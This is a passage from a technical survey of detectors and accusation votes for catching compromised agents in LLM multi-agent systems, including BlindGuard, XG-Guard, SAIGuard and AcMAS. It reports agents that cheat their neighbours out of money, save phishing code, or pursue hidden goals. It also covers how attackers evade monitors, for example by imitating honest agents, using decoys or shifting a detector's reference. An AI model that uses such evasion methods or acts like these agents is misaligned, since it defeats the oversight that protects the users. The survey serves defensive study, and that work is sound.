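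Questioning broke up the unanimity in eight of the nine rows, but the agents didn't return to their independent judgements. On TradingAgents, it recovered 30 points with DeepSeek and 14 with GPT-OSS 120B, which left both well below the independent vote. On RehabTeam, every model lost a further 13 to 16 points, as agents ended up accusing components that worked properly. Questioning also used the most tokens of any phase. On TradingAgents, the full protocol used roughly 80 to 110 times as many tokens as the single judge.

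### No voter was trying to lie

Some voters had behaved much as a compromised agent would, such as the News Analyst that invented a scandal. But the planted faults affected only the agents' work on the task. During the investigation, every agent received the same instructions to be objective and admit its own mistakes, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues told none of them to deceive the others. Their results are therefore about finding faults, and don't show how well the vote would work if a voter lied.

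An attacker that controls the News Analyst could keep control of it during the vote, and the vote weights would do little to stop the attacker. On TradingAgents, a false accusation against one honest peer has a weight of 0.68, the same as a true one, out of a maximum of 0.75.

The vote also did badly on the planted fault that most resembles concealment. The Bull Researcher is supposed to argue for buying the stock, and in this scenario it claimed to do so while undermining the case. The independent vote identified it in 12% of runs with DeepSeek, 24% with GPT-OSS 120B and none with GPT-OSS 20B.

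### Questioning agents that hide their intent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, built a detector, AgentXposed, for agents that appear cooperative while working against the group. It replaces the peer vote with a language model that watches and questions the agents. The procedure borrows from psychology and from police work:

1. **Profile.** The model rates each agent on the six traits of HEXACO, a human personality test that includes honesty, agreeableness and conscientiousness.
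2. **Monitor.** It updates the ratings as the agent speaks. If they have moved by more than one point on average, questioning begins.
3. **Question.** It asks follow-up questions modelled on the Reid technique, a method of interrogating criminal suspects, and rates the answers. The size of the total shift decides whether it identifies the agent as malicious.

For example, if the coder's honesty and conscientiousness ratings each fall by three points, its agreeableness rating falls by two and the other three don't change, the average change is 8/6, or 1.33, and the coder is questioned.

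Xie and colleagues put one malicious agent in each team and ran four hidden attacks under three communication structures. They tested detection on conversations about multiple-choice questions. Each range in the table covers the results from all three structures.

| Attack | What the malicious agent does | Share of attackers caught | Innocent agents among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | Keeps arguing for a defensible but inferior answer | 74–78% | 16–19% |
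| Reframing | Shifts the discussion to a different problem | 66–70% | 21–23% |
| Fake injection | Presents invented facts as settled knowledge | 66–68% | 21–23% |
| Execution delay | Prolongs the work with needless detail | 56–64% | 22–25% |

About one in six to one in four accusations were against an innocent agent. Xie and colleagues don't report how many innocent agents they tested, so we can't calculate a false-positive rate. Every team also had an attacker, so accusations were more likely to be right than in ordinary use, where most teams have none.

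Execution delay was the hardest attack to catch, and a vote on the answer would miss it too. In teams where all agents talked to each other, it raised token use on one set of questions by 68% but lowered accuracy only from 85% to 83%. AgentXposed caught up to 95% of attackers that made no effort to hide, such as agents that confidently stated false facts.

The hidden attacks weren't strictly unknown, because the detector's prompt instructed the model to look for "overcomplications" and attempts to steer the group to suboptimal solutions, which closely describes two of the four attacks. The prompt also instructed the model to explore patterns of disagreement with the consensus. In one case Xie and colleagues describe, the detector treated an agent as suspicious because it rejected the widely accepted answer to a history question. That agent was malicious, but an honest agent that disagrees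 with a misled majority could look the same.

### What an accuser needs to see

An agent can't judge work it never saw. In POIROT, each agent's log contains only the exchanges it took part in, so in a chain the reporter would have no record of which pages the researcher read. The classical diagnosis theorem requires enough peers to test each agent, and a peer can't test an agent without the relevant records.

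*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the records matter. The researchers built 975 pairs of business tasks on three protocols that agents use to find and message one another: Agent2Agent (A2A), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). In one version of each task, a participant with ordinary privileges misuses something it controls, such as the description of its own service. A payment team might then pick the wrong service to confirm that a payment was approved.

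For the audit, they asked a language model to name the responsible agent in each run where the misuse had caused harm. The model read each run in two forms. The first contained only the records that the protocol keeps by itself. The second added links showing how the system had selected a participant, what that participant delivered, who used it and what changed as a result. The model and its prompt were the same for both forms.

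They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of named agents that are guilty, with recall $R$, the share of guilty agents that the auditor names:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If only the researcher is at fault and the auditor names both the researcher and the coder, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. If the auditor names only the coder, all three scores are zero.

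| Protocol | Protocol's own records | With links across agents |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

ANP's own records covered identities, logins and calls, but did not connect a result to the agent that later relied on it. BCS did better because a central coordinator logs who talked to whom. But its F1 was only 11.1% for attacks in which the wrong participant got into the task, because the log didn't record how that participant had been chosen.

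These figures apply to one auditor that knew harm had occurred and could trust the log. Liu and colleagues excluded collusion and assumed that the attacker couldn't tamper with other agents or the infrastructure. They also designed the extra records to follow the path that their attacks take, so the records might be incomplete for an attack that takes another path. If a log contained faked tool calls, as some did in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, an auditor that trusted it could accuse the wrong agent.

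Extra evidence greatly helped the auditor in Agent-Canary-Mas, whereas in POIROT the judge that saw everything did worse than voters who each saw a part. Two differences between the studies may explain this. The TradingAgents judge in POIROT had to find the culprit in a very long log, while the auditor received explicit links from cause to effect. Agents in POIROT also received their peers' opinions about who was guilty, whereas the auditor received records of what had happened. A vote in which every agent sees those linked records but none of its peers' suspicions would be worth testing.

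### Setting up an accusation vote

The best-supported design choice is to have each agent write down its assessment and vote before it learns what the others concluded. A secret ballot alone doesn't ensure this. POIROT's votes were all private, but the agents still converged in some of them because the assessments had already revealed every agent's suspicions. If the agents need to discuss the case, they can do so after the system has stored their votes, and the operator can then see which agents changed their answers.

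On POIROT's assessment form, agents must back each accusation with a quotation or paraphrase from the log. Nobody has tested how much this requirement contributes, but quotations have a practical advantage because ordinary code can check whether the quoted words are in the log. The code can't check whether a quotation supports the accusation, so a compromised researcher agent could quote the coder's real installation command and present it as the cause of the problem.

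Agents should also be free to accuse nobody. On TradingAgents, when GPT-OSS 20B voted directly from the log, it accused 7.6 of the 15 components on average. When it wrote an assessment first, it abstained in 55% of votes, and roughly 70% of the remaining votes were exactly right. This raised the group's accuracy from 37% to 67%.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest asking each agent for a single root cause, or dividing each vote by the number of components it accuses. Dividing the votes wouldn't have corrected the invoice team's result after its agents read the assessments, because the memory appeared in every vote and would still have led the researcher by 3 to 1. Asking for a single root cause looks more promising when there is only one culprit, but it would hide a second.

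When some agents abstain, a lying voter can have more influence on the verdict. On RehabTeam with GPT-OSS 20B, an average of only about 1.2 of the three agents accused anyone in the independent vote, so a single compromised agent that always votes could often have decided the verdict alone. The operator could guard against this by requiring accusations from a minimum number of agents before isolating anyone. In a team of three with one liar, that minimum would have to be two, and both honest agents would then have to identify the culprit.

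## Detectors that score how far an agent departs from the group

An accusation vote needs agents that can judge one another's work and will report honestly. Software can instead compare the agents' messages and flag the agents whose messages least resemble the rest. A compromised agent then has no vote to misuse, but its messages still help define what counts as normal.

### From a conversation to a graph

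To compare messages, a detector first converts each one into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents its meaning. BlindGuard and several related detectors use Sentence-BERT, a small language model that gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is cosine similarity, which treats them as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

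Each agent is a node in a graph that stores the embedding of the agent's latest message, and the message links between agents are the edges. If the invoice team works as a chain, the researcher's node stores the embedding of its library recommendation and has edges to the planner's and coder's nodes.

A detector can read such a graph one round at a time or connect the rounds. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) connects them by giving every agent a new node in each round and linking it to the messages the agent read from the previous round, so the graph also records how an error spreads. It then compresses the graph, tries to reconstruct it, and removes the agent with the largest reconstruction error.

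Embeddings capture a message's topic better than its truth. A recommendation for the attacker's library and one for a safe library might differ only in the library's name, so their embeddings would probably be close.

### Learning from labelled attacks

G-Safeguard, the supervised detector by Wang and colleagues, uses a graph neural network, a model that repeatedly updates each node's numbers by mixing in those of its neighbours. The network estimates the probability that each agent is under attack, and training adjusts it to reduce a penalty for estimates that differ from the labels.

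Labels let the network learn the signs of a particular attack, including those that don't depend on how many agents are compromised. But it may learn nothing about attacks that leave other signs, and somebody has to collect and label the examples.

### How BlindGuard imitates attacks

BlindGuard trains on normal conversations only. Miao and colleagues published the final version in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics. The detector describes each agent $i$ at three levels:

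$$z_i = g_\theta\left(x_i \,\Big\|\, \sum_{j} \hat{A}_{ij}\,x_j \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} x_k\right)$$

The first term, $x_i$, is the embedding of the agent's own message. The second combines the embeddings of its neighbours, with weights $\hat{A}_{ij}$ taken from the topology, and the third is the average embedding over all $N$ agents. The symbol $\|$ joins these vectors end to end, and the encoder $g_\theta$, a small neural network, turns the result into a new vector $z_i$. The system-wide average is included because an agent surrounded by accomplices may match its neighbours but still differ from the system as a whole.

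Since the training data contain no attacks, Miao and colleagues make substitutes. They choose some agents at random and add noise to their embeddings:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha\,\lVert x_i \rVert\,\frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert \epsilon_i \rVert}$$

The vector $\epsilon_i$ points in a random direction, and $\alpha$ sets the length of the noise relative to the embedding. All the main experiments use $\alpha = 0.8$. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so this noise rotates the embedding by about $\arctan 0.8 \approx 39°$.

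Detection depends on the amount of noise. With $\alpha = 0.03$, the embedding turns by less than 2°, and the AUC for prompt injection on common-sense questions was 52.4%, close to chance. The AUC was between 72.9% and 75.1% for $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.8, and fell to 62.7% at $\alpha = 10$, where the noise overwhelms the message.

The encoder then learns to separate normal agents from corrupted ones. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

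$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i} \log\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + \sum_{k \notin P_i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between $z_i$ and $z_j$, $P_i$ is the set of other agents with the same label as agent $i$ (normal or corrupted), and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose that $\tau = 0.5$ and that a normal agent has a similarity of 0.9 with another normal agent and 0.5 with a corrupted one. The fraction is then 0.69, and the loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If training lowers the similarity with the corrupted agent to 0, the fraction rises to 0.86 and the loss falls to 0.15. This method is called contrastive learning. Miao and colleagues preferred it to an ordinary classifier because a classifier might fit the artificial attacks too closely.

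It's doubtful that the noise represents real attacks well. In an appendix, Miao and colleagues describe the corrupted examples as "semantics-aware", but their formula sets the direction of the noise without regard to meaning. A real attacker writes text, whereas a random shift probably produces an embedding that no ordinary text would have. The encoder could therefore learn to recognise noise without learning much about deception.

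### An implicit majority vote

After training, BlindGuard gives each agent the score

$$s(v_i) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

This is the agent's average similarity to the group, counting itself, with the sign reversed. A higher score means a more unusual agent. Suppose four agents have vectors at 0°, 10°, 20° and 90°, leaving the learned encoder aside:

| Agent's angle | Similarity to 0°, 10°, 20° and 90° | Score |
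|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000, 0.985, 0.940, 0.000 | −0.731 |
| 10° | 0.985, 1.000, 0.985, 0.174 | −0.786 |
| 20° | 0.940, 0.985, 1.000, 0.342 | −0.817 |
| 90° | 0.000, 0.174, 0.342, 1.000 | −0.379 |

The agent at 90° has the highest score, so the detector flags it. If that agent is the attacker, this is the right result.

Now suppose the agents at 0°, 10° and 20° are the attackers and the one at 90° is honest. The angles are the same, so the scores are too, and the detector flags the only honest agent.

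In this sense the score is an implicit majority vote. If $u_i$ is $z_i$ scaled to length 1 and $\bar{u}$ is the average of these scaled vectors over all agents, the score equals $-u_i \cdot \bar{u}$. Each agent contributes a vector of the same length to the average, and the detector flags the agent whose vector is least aligned with it.

Honest agents also need to resemble one another, which an ordinary vote on a fixed list of options doesn't require. Suppose two attackers send identical messages, while three honest agents send messages whose vectors are at right angles to the attackers' and to one another's. Each attacker scores −0.4 and each honest agent −0.2, so all three honest agents look more suspicious, although they are in the majority. Real messages about one task would rarely differ this much, but a planner, a coder and a reviewer do write quite different things.

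The learned encoder changes the angles, but it can't remove this dependence on the group. Two of its three inputs are averages that include any compromised agents, and it has no record of which answer is correct.

### Results with three attackers in eight

Miao and colleagues tested the detector against prompt injection, tool attacks and memory poisoning in chains, trees, stars and random graphs. Every run had exactly three compromised agents, and the detector flagged the three agents with the highest scores. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this set-up had eight agents, so honest agents were always in the majority.

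The prompt injection tests used common-sense questions from CSQA, exam questions from MMLU and arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. The tool attacks came from InjecAgent, a collection of tasks with malicious instructions hidden in tool output. The memory poisoning tests used CSQA and PoisonRAG, which plants false material for agents to retrieve. All agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and attack success was measured after three rounds of messages. The table gives ranges across the four topologies.

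| Attack and data | AUC, G-Safeguard | AUC, BlindGuard | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 99.1–100% | 74.7–85.8% | 33.0–50.3% | 22.0–30.0% |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 98.7–99.1% | 83.6–86.2% | 32.0–41.0% | 19.3–26.7% |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 98.2–99.1% | 59.6–75.6% | 9.8–14.5% | 6.4–8.5% |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 98.2–100% | 79.6–93.8% | 39.8–48.0% | 12.5–17.7% |
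| Memory poisoning, PoisonRAG | 98.7–100% | 76.9–89.3% | 18.0–26.0% | 6.7–10.0% |
| Memory poisoning, CSQA | 93.8–96.4% | 72.9–76.4% | 21.3–27.0% | 7.0–9.3% |

BlindGuard reduced attack success in every case, but G-Safeguard was far better at finding the attackers. Miao and colleagues treat G-Safeguard as an upper bound because it is trained on labelled attacks.

BlindGuard flags as many agents as there are attackers, so it wrongly flags one honest agent for every attacker it misses. Miao and colleagues seem to have calculated AUC from these flags instead of the underlying scores. Nearly all their AUC values are multiples of 1/225, as expected from three flags in each of 60 eight-agent runs. If so, an AUC of 80% means the detector caught 75% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 15% of the honest agents.

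Attack success is a poor guide to detection accuracy. On CSQA, G-Safeguard found nearly every attacker, but about 19% of attacks still counted as successful. Many of these cases may be ordinary mistakes, because every wrong answer counts, whatever its cause. Flagging an honest agent can also stop an attack. In one star network, BlindGuard flagged the honest hub, which kept the false answer from reaching the outer agents.

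The damage also depends on the model the agents run on. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, AUC was similar, but attack success for prompt injection on CSQA in a random graph was 46.0% with BlindGuard, compared with 30.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, the rates were 75.3% on Qwen3-8B and 42.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Even when a detector cuts off the same agents, more attacks can succeed if the remaining agents are easier to mislead.

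The operator of a real system wouldn't know there were three attackers. When Miao and colleagues allowed only two flags on the MMLU questions, attack success was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than with three. They also replaced the three flags with a fixed cut-off on the score. For prompt injection on CSQA, this made little difference except in the star, where attack success rose from 22.0% to 27.0%. For memory poisoning, attack success rose from 9.3% to 15.7% in the star and from 8.7% to 15.0% in the random graph.

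When there was no attack, accuracy with BlindGuard was the same as without a defence in seven of eight settings and 1.7 points lower in the other. This is reassuring for multiple-choice questions that any agent can answer, but it doesn't show what would happen if the detector wrongly cut off the only agent able to install software.

### When the attack type changes

Miao and colleagues trained both detectors in the prompt injection setting, then tested them on memory poisoning, an attack type missing from the training data. Both settings used CSQA questions. The table adds two results from their other experiments for comparison. One is G-Safeguard's result in the main experiment, where it had evidently trained on labelled memory attacks. The other comes from applying BlindGuard's score directly to the Sentence-BERT embeddings, with no trained encoder.

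| Detector, tested on memory poisoning | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, trained on memory poisoning | 94.7% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| G-Safeguard, trained on prompt injection | 59.6% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 60.4% |
| BlindGuard, trained in the prompt injection setting | 73.3% | 78.7% | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| BlindGuard's score without training | 72.9% | 71.4% | 71.6% | 74.7% |

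G-Safeguard lost more than 30 points when the attack type changed. BlindGuard did about as well as in the main experiment, as expected of a detector that never trained on real attacks. BlindGuard scored higher in this comparison because G-Safeguard got worse, and it still scored well below G-Safeguard's result with the right labels.

The untrained comparison of each agent with its group beat the transferred G-Safeguard by 8 to 14 points in every topology. Training on imitation attacks added another 0.4 to 7.2 points, so most of BlindGuard's advantage in this test came from the comparison.

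Training helped more against prompt injection on CSQA, where it added 7 to 20 points in three topologies. In the random graph, the untrained score did better (77.8% versus 75.1%), although Miao and colleagues describe it as consistently inferior.

Better detection didn't always reduce attack success. In the random graph, BlindGuard's AUC was 18 points higher than the transferred G-Safeguard's, but attack success was 13.3% with either detector. The test also covers only one change of attack type, in one direction and on one set of questions, so it can't show how well BlindGuard works against unknown attacks in general.

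### Attackers that try to blend in

An attacker that knows how BlindGuard works could try to write more like the honest agents. Miao and colleagues gave their attackers the correct answer and told them to imitate the reasoning behind it while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC hardly changed, at 76.0% to 83.6% compared with 74.7% to 85.8% for ordinary prompt injection on the same questions. But these attackers followed a fixed instruction and couldn't try several versions of a message to find the one with the lowest score.

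In another experiment, one of three attackers acted as a decoy, writing something unrelated to the question to distract from its two accomplices. BlindGuard still reduced attack success, for example from 35.7% to 17.3% in the star network. Flagging three agents makes this attack less dangerous, because two flags remain for the accomplices after the decoy is flagged. A detector that could flag only one agent might miss both accomplices.

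Some malicious agents escaped detection simply by staying on topic and adding plausible caveats. On a question about the probability that a boy would have to hand in his homework, for example, one such caveat was that substitute teachers often collect homework too. These messages were close in meaning to the honest ones. BlindGuard could also flag an honest agent because it used an unusual format or made an extra assumption.

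The researcher agent in the invoice example would be hard to catch for the same reason. It would write a normal-looking comparison of libraries that ended with the wrong name.

### Three later detectors and their set-ups

Three later studies used BlindGuard as a baseline. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes XG-Guard, a detector that adds evidence from individual words. The paper shares several authors with BlindGuard. SAIGuard, by Shi and colleagues, estimates a message's effect before delivering it. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AcMAS, a detector that examines the internal activity of the agents' models.

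The studies share several sets of questions and attacks, but their numbers aren't directly comparable. The table shows attack success for memory poisoning on PoisonRAG, which all of them used. The figures are averages over four topologies, except those from Xu and colleagues.

| Study | Compromised agents | Attack success rate is the share of | No defence | BlindGuard | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
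| Miao and colleagues | 3 of 8 | agents | 23% | 8% | – |
| Pan and colleagues | 3 of 8 | agents | 22% | 11% | 4% |
| Shi and colleagues | 3 of 8 | tasks | 51% | 40% | 3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 0–40% | attacks | 87% | 15% | 5% |

BlindGuard reduced the attack's success by about half or more in three of the studies, but by only about a fifth in the study by Shi and colleagues. The agents' models also differ, since Xu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B and the other figures come from GPT-4o-mini. Detectors in different rows therefore can't be ranked against each other. Comparisons within a row are more informative, although in each case the researchers who built the new detector also ran the baseline.

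### XG-Guard: evidence from single words

An attack may be visible in only a few words of a long message, and a single embedding of the whole message can dilute them. XG-Guard therefore also embeds every token. It averages the agents' embeddings into two "themes" for the conversation, one from whole messages and one from tokens, and measures how far each agent is from both. Pan and colleagues state that this assumes most agents in the conversation are benign, so XG-Guard shares BlindGuard's weakness when attackers are in the majority.

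XG-Guard trains by comparing each agent with the theme of its own conversation and with the theme of a different one. It uses the mismatched theme in place of an attack, so it mainly learns to detect messages that don't fit the discussion.

It then combines the two scores as

$$s = \hat{s}^{\text{message}} + \text{Cov}(\hat{s}^{\text{message}}, \hat{s}^{\text{token}})\,\hat{s}^{\text{token}}$$

The hats mark scores rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agents that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on it. If an agent has a message score of 1 and a token score of 2, a covariance of 0.8 gives a total of 2.6. With a covariance of −0.8, the high token score makes the agent look less suspicious, and the total is −0.6.

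This correction is necessary because a few conspicuous words can shift the token theme towards the attackers. When Pan and colleagues averaged the two scores instead, the AUC for tool attacks in a tree was 48.3%, about chance. The message score alone gave 90.7%, and the full formula gave 99.6%. The formula relies on the message score whenever the two disagree, so it can't help when whole messages are misleading.

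XG-Guard had a higher AUC than BlindGuard in all 24 combinations of attack, dataset and topology. Its AUC ranged from 87.1% to 99.6%, and BlindGuard's from 56.0% to 94.2%. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where BlindGuard scored between 56.0% and 74.2% and XG-Guard between 97.3% and 98.7%. Two of XG-Guard's 24 values are below the 90% that Pan and colleagues claim for all settings. For memory poisoning on CSQA, attack success averaged 2% with XG-Guard and 14% with BlindGuard. For prompt injection on CSQA in a random graph, attack success was 25.0% with both detectors, even though their AUCs differed by 16 points.

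An investigator can also use the token scores to see which words raised suspicion, such as "find the personal details" in one case. The scores sometimes highlight punctuation too, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the text encoder mixing information from nearby words into each token.

### SAIGuard: checking a message before delivery

BlindGuard and XG-Guard score agents on messages they have already written. By then, a compromised agent may have leaked data through a tool. SAIGuard checks each message before the recipient acts on it, using a standard drawn from earlier benign runs rather than from the other agents present.

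The software attaches the message's embedding to the recipient's node and passes the graph through a two-layer neural network. Each layer imitates one round of communication. In the invoice chain, the simulated effect of a message to the researcher could reach the coder and then the reviewer, but not the reporter. The simulation doesn't require a language model to generate replies, so it only roughly estimates what the agents would do.

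A second network then tries to reconstruct the resulting state of each agent and of the whole system. It has trained only on benign runs, so Shi and colleagues expect it to reconstruct unfamiliar states poorly. SAIGuard flags a message if any reconstruction error exceeds

$$\text{median} + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the benign errors from their median. If five benign errors are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2, the MAD is 1 and the cut-off is 6.45. Replacing the 4 with 400 wouldn't change the cut-off, so one unusual benign run has little effect on it. The operator can set the cut-off without examples of attacks.

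Attack success and accuracy, averaged over four topologies, were as follows. The last attack alters messages in transit between honest agents.

| Attack | Success, BlindGuard | Success, XG-Guard | Success, SAIGuard | Accuracy, BlindGuard | Accuracy, SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 12.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Tool attack | 28.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% | 55.0% | 88.2% |
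| Memory poisoning | 39.8% | 39.0% | 3.4% | 75.2% | 94.3% |
| Altered messages | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Much of this advantage may come from SAIGuard acting before an agent is compromised. When it detects a malicious prompt aimed at an agent, it replaces the prompt with a benign one. BlindGuard and XG-Guard start with agents that are already hostile and can only cut them off. The accuracy measure adds to the difference, because it counts a task as correct if at least half of all the agents answer correctly. With three of eight agents hostile, four of the five honest ones have to be right, whereas any four of the eight will do if SAIGuard has kept those three from becoming hostile.

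Removing the simulation lowered SAIGuard's F1 for identifying harmful messages on PoisonRAG only from 98.7% to 96.0%. Shi and colleagues measured detection of harmful messages, not compromised agents, and report no AUC to compare with BlindGuard's. SAIGuard would have no malicious prompt to intercept if the attacker had altered a model's weights before the system started.

### AcMAS: activations instead of messages

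An agent that writes like its peers may still process the task differently. AcMAS looks for this in activations, the internal numbers that the hidden-state version of CP-WBFT also reads. It takes the activations of the last layer at the final token of the agent's response, scales them to length 1, and compares them with an average from known benign runs:

$$\delta_i = 1 - \text{sim}(h_i, \mu_{\text{normal}})$$

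Here $h_i$ is the agent's activation vector and $\mu_{\text{normal}}$ is the benign average. AcMAS flags the agent if $\delta_i$ exceeds 0.12, an angle of about 28°.

AcMAS avoids the implicit vote by comparing each agent with a benign average from earlier runs. In the example with attackers at 0°, 10° and 20°, suppose this average is at 90°. The attackers then have distances of 1.00, 0.83 and 0.66, while the honest agent has a distance of 0, so AcMAS flags all three attackers even though they outnumber the honest agent.

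Xu and colleagues tested tool attacks, memory poisoning, and prompt injections written to look like normal requests. They compared a synchronous system, where agents work in shared rounds, with an asynchronous one, where each agent acts whenever its next task is ready. The ranges cover five datasets.

| Measure | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, synchronous | 90.6–94.3% | 78.1–82.2% | 98.7–99.5% |
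| AUC, asynchronous | 61.4–70.6% | 50.3–55.2% | 97.6–98.8% |
| False-positive rate, synchronous | 20–26% | 30–35% | 4–6% |
| False-positive rate, asynchronous | 45–50% | 52–56% | 5–7% |

BlindGuard's AUC was similar to its original results in the synchronous system but fell almost to chance in the asynchronous one. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of rounds, because BlindGuard and G-Safeguard are designed for a graph of messages written at the same stage. Agents working on different tasks are also less likely to write similar messages. The share of attackers varied too, from none to 40% of the agents. If the BlindGuard baseline still flagged three agents in every run, it would have raised false alarms in any run with fewer than three attackers.

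AcMAS needs little benign data, as its F1 levelled off at around 50 recorded runs. It learns normal behaviour without attack data, but Xu and colleagues set its cut-off on validation data to balance false alarms against missed attacks, which requires some examples of attacks. F1 stayed above 0.92 for cut-offs from 0.10 to 0.14, so the exact value mattered little on these attacks. An unknown attack that changes the activations less could still fall below the cut-off.

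It's also unclear whether AcMAS detects corrupted reasoning or only unusual text in the agent's input. The activations at the final token reflect everything the agent has read, including the attacker's instructions. Testing AcMAS on prompts that are equally unusual but harmless would help to distinguish the two.

A fixed reference becomes outdated when the work changes. Xu and colleagues found that performance dropped in a new domain but recovered after they added 50 to 100 benign runs from it. In synchronous systems, AcMAS also updates its reference after every round, combining 70% of the old reference with 30% of the average of the agents it has just classified as normal. Without these updates, F1 on one set of questions fell from 0.95 to 0.87.

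The updates add data from the current group to the reference, so attackers that escape detection can shift it. F1 stayed above 0.90 with up to half of the agents compromised but declined beyond that as the reference became less reliable. Xu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could shift the reference gradually without being detected.

AcMAS also needs a separate reference for each kind of model and, like the hidden-state version of CP-WBFT, access to the model's internals.

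## Isolating a flagged agent and repairing the system

Suppose a detector or an accusation vote has correctly flagged the researcher in the invoice team. The operator can respond in several ways, and each leaves some of the damage in place:

| Response | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the researcher's trust | Colleagues give its messages less weight | The messages still arrive |
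| Withdraw its tool rights | It can no longer browse or write to memory | It can still argue for the attacker's library |
| Remove its message links | Colleagues stop receiving its messages | It can still write to the shared memory |
| Replace it | A fresh agent takes over the role | The replacement can read the false approval |
| Roll back the shared memory | The false approval disappears | The library is still installed |

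### Cutting the message links

BlindGuard, which flags the agents whose messages least resemble the group's, responds by removing links. Miao and colleagues print the rule as

$$E^{(t+1)} = \left\{ e_{ij} \in E^{(t)} : v_i \notin V_{\text{atk}}^{(t)} \right\}$$

Here $E^{(t)}$ is the set of links in round $t$, $e_{ij}$ is the link from agent $i$ to agent $j$, and $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of flagged agents. The rule keeps a link only if its sender is outside the flagged set, so the researcher would still receive messages. In their text, Miao and colleagues describe cutting links in both directions, which would also require $v_j \notin V_{\text{atk}}$. A compromised agent that still receives messages and has a browser could pass other agents' data to the attacker.

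If the detector flags the researcher in the chain, cutting communication in both directions removes the researcher's links to the planner and the coder. The planner's instructions then reach no other agent, and the coder has only the user's request to work from. In the tree, the planner also writes directly to the coder, so the team loses one link and carries on without web research. Flagging the coder in the tree would do more harm, since it would remove three of the four links and leave the reviewer and the reporter with none. A complete graph loses four of its ten links whichever agent the detector flags, and the other four agents can still all reach one another.

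The rule doesn't affect the shared memory, which is not a message link, so the researcher agent can keep adding notes there until the operator also withdraws the agent's write access.

### Claims that outlive their source

Removing a flagged agent's links stops only its future messages. If the coder and the reviewer have already accepted the researcher's claim, both can repeat it in the next round over links the rule left intact, and the recipients would see it coming from an agent that has not been flagged.

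Long-term memory can preserve the claim for much longer. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested undefended agents in 16 scenarios by sending them malicious text in emails or calendar invitations. The agents saved it to memory in 98% of cases on average. Once retrieved, the false memories took effect 60% of the time on average. This activation rate was lower for ExpeL, an agent design that treats memories as examples of earlier work instead of established facts.

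As *MemHarmBench* (2026) points out, an agent may also turn an outsider's instruction into a standing rule of its own and keep following it in later sessions, after the original text is gone. If the agent has reworded the instruction, searching its memory for the attacker's text or web address would miss the rule.

### Eight simulated towns

An experiment by Emergence AI, a start-up in New York, shows how much an attack can leave behind when nobody cleans up. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the company started eight identical simulated towns on 29 June 2026. Each had ten agents with more than 120 tools, including tools for stealing money and setting fires. Seven towns each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth used several. Most towns ran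 for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, but the town running on Grok died out on the fourth day, as the business magazine Inc. Russia reports.

Emergence AI attacked the towns in three ways:

1. From day 4, phishing messages offered free credits and supplied code to run. The first two waves linked to a malicious web page, and the third put the instructions in the message itself.
2. On day 10, a forged memo from the town hall warned that human lawmakers planned to shut the town down.
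3. On day 13, a search tool appeared that let agents read one another's private notes. The agents were told openly that it came from a hack.

In all seven towns that the phishing reached, agents recognised the threat and warned others, but some ran the code or saved it. Qubit reports that no town removed the traces afterwards. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as "valuable technical documentation". In the Gemini town, one agent identified the attack within minutes but later copied the attacker's style to cheat its neighbours out of money.

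Another agent in the Gemini town tried to open the attacker's link 46 hours after the campaign ended. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes the link as an address the agents had remembered. In Qubit's more detailed account, the attempt failed because the page was offline, and the agent had found the link in an old message. If so, cleaning the agents' notes would not have been enough, because the message archive also served as memory.

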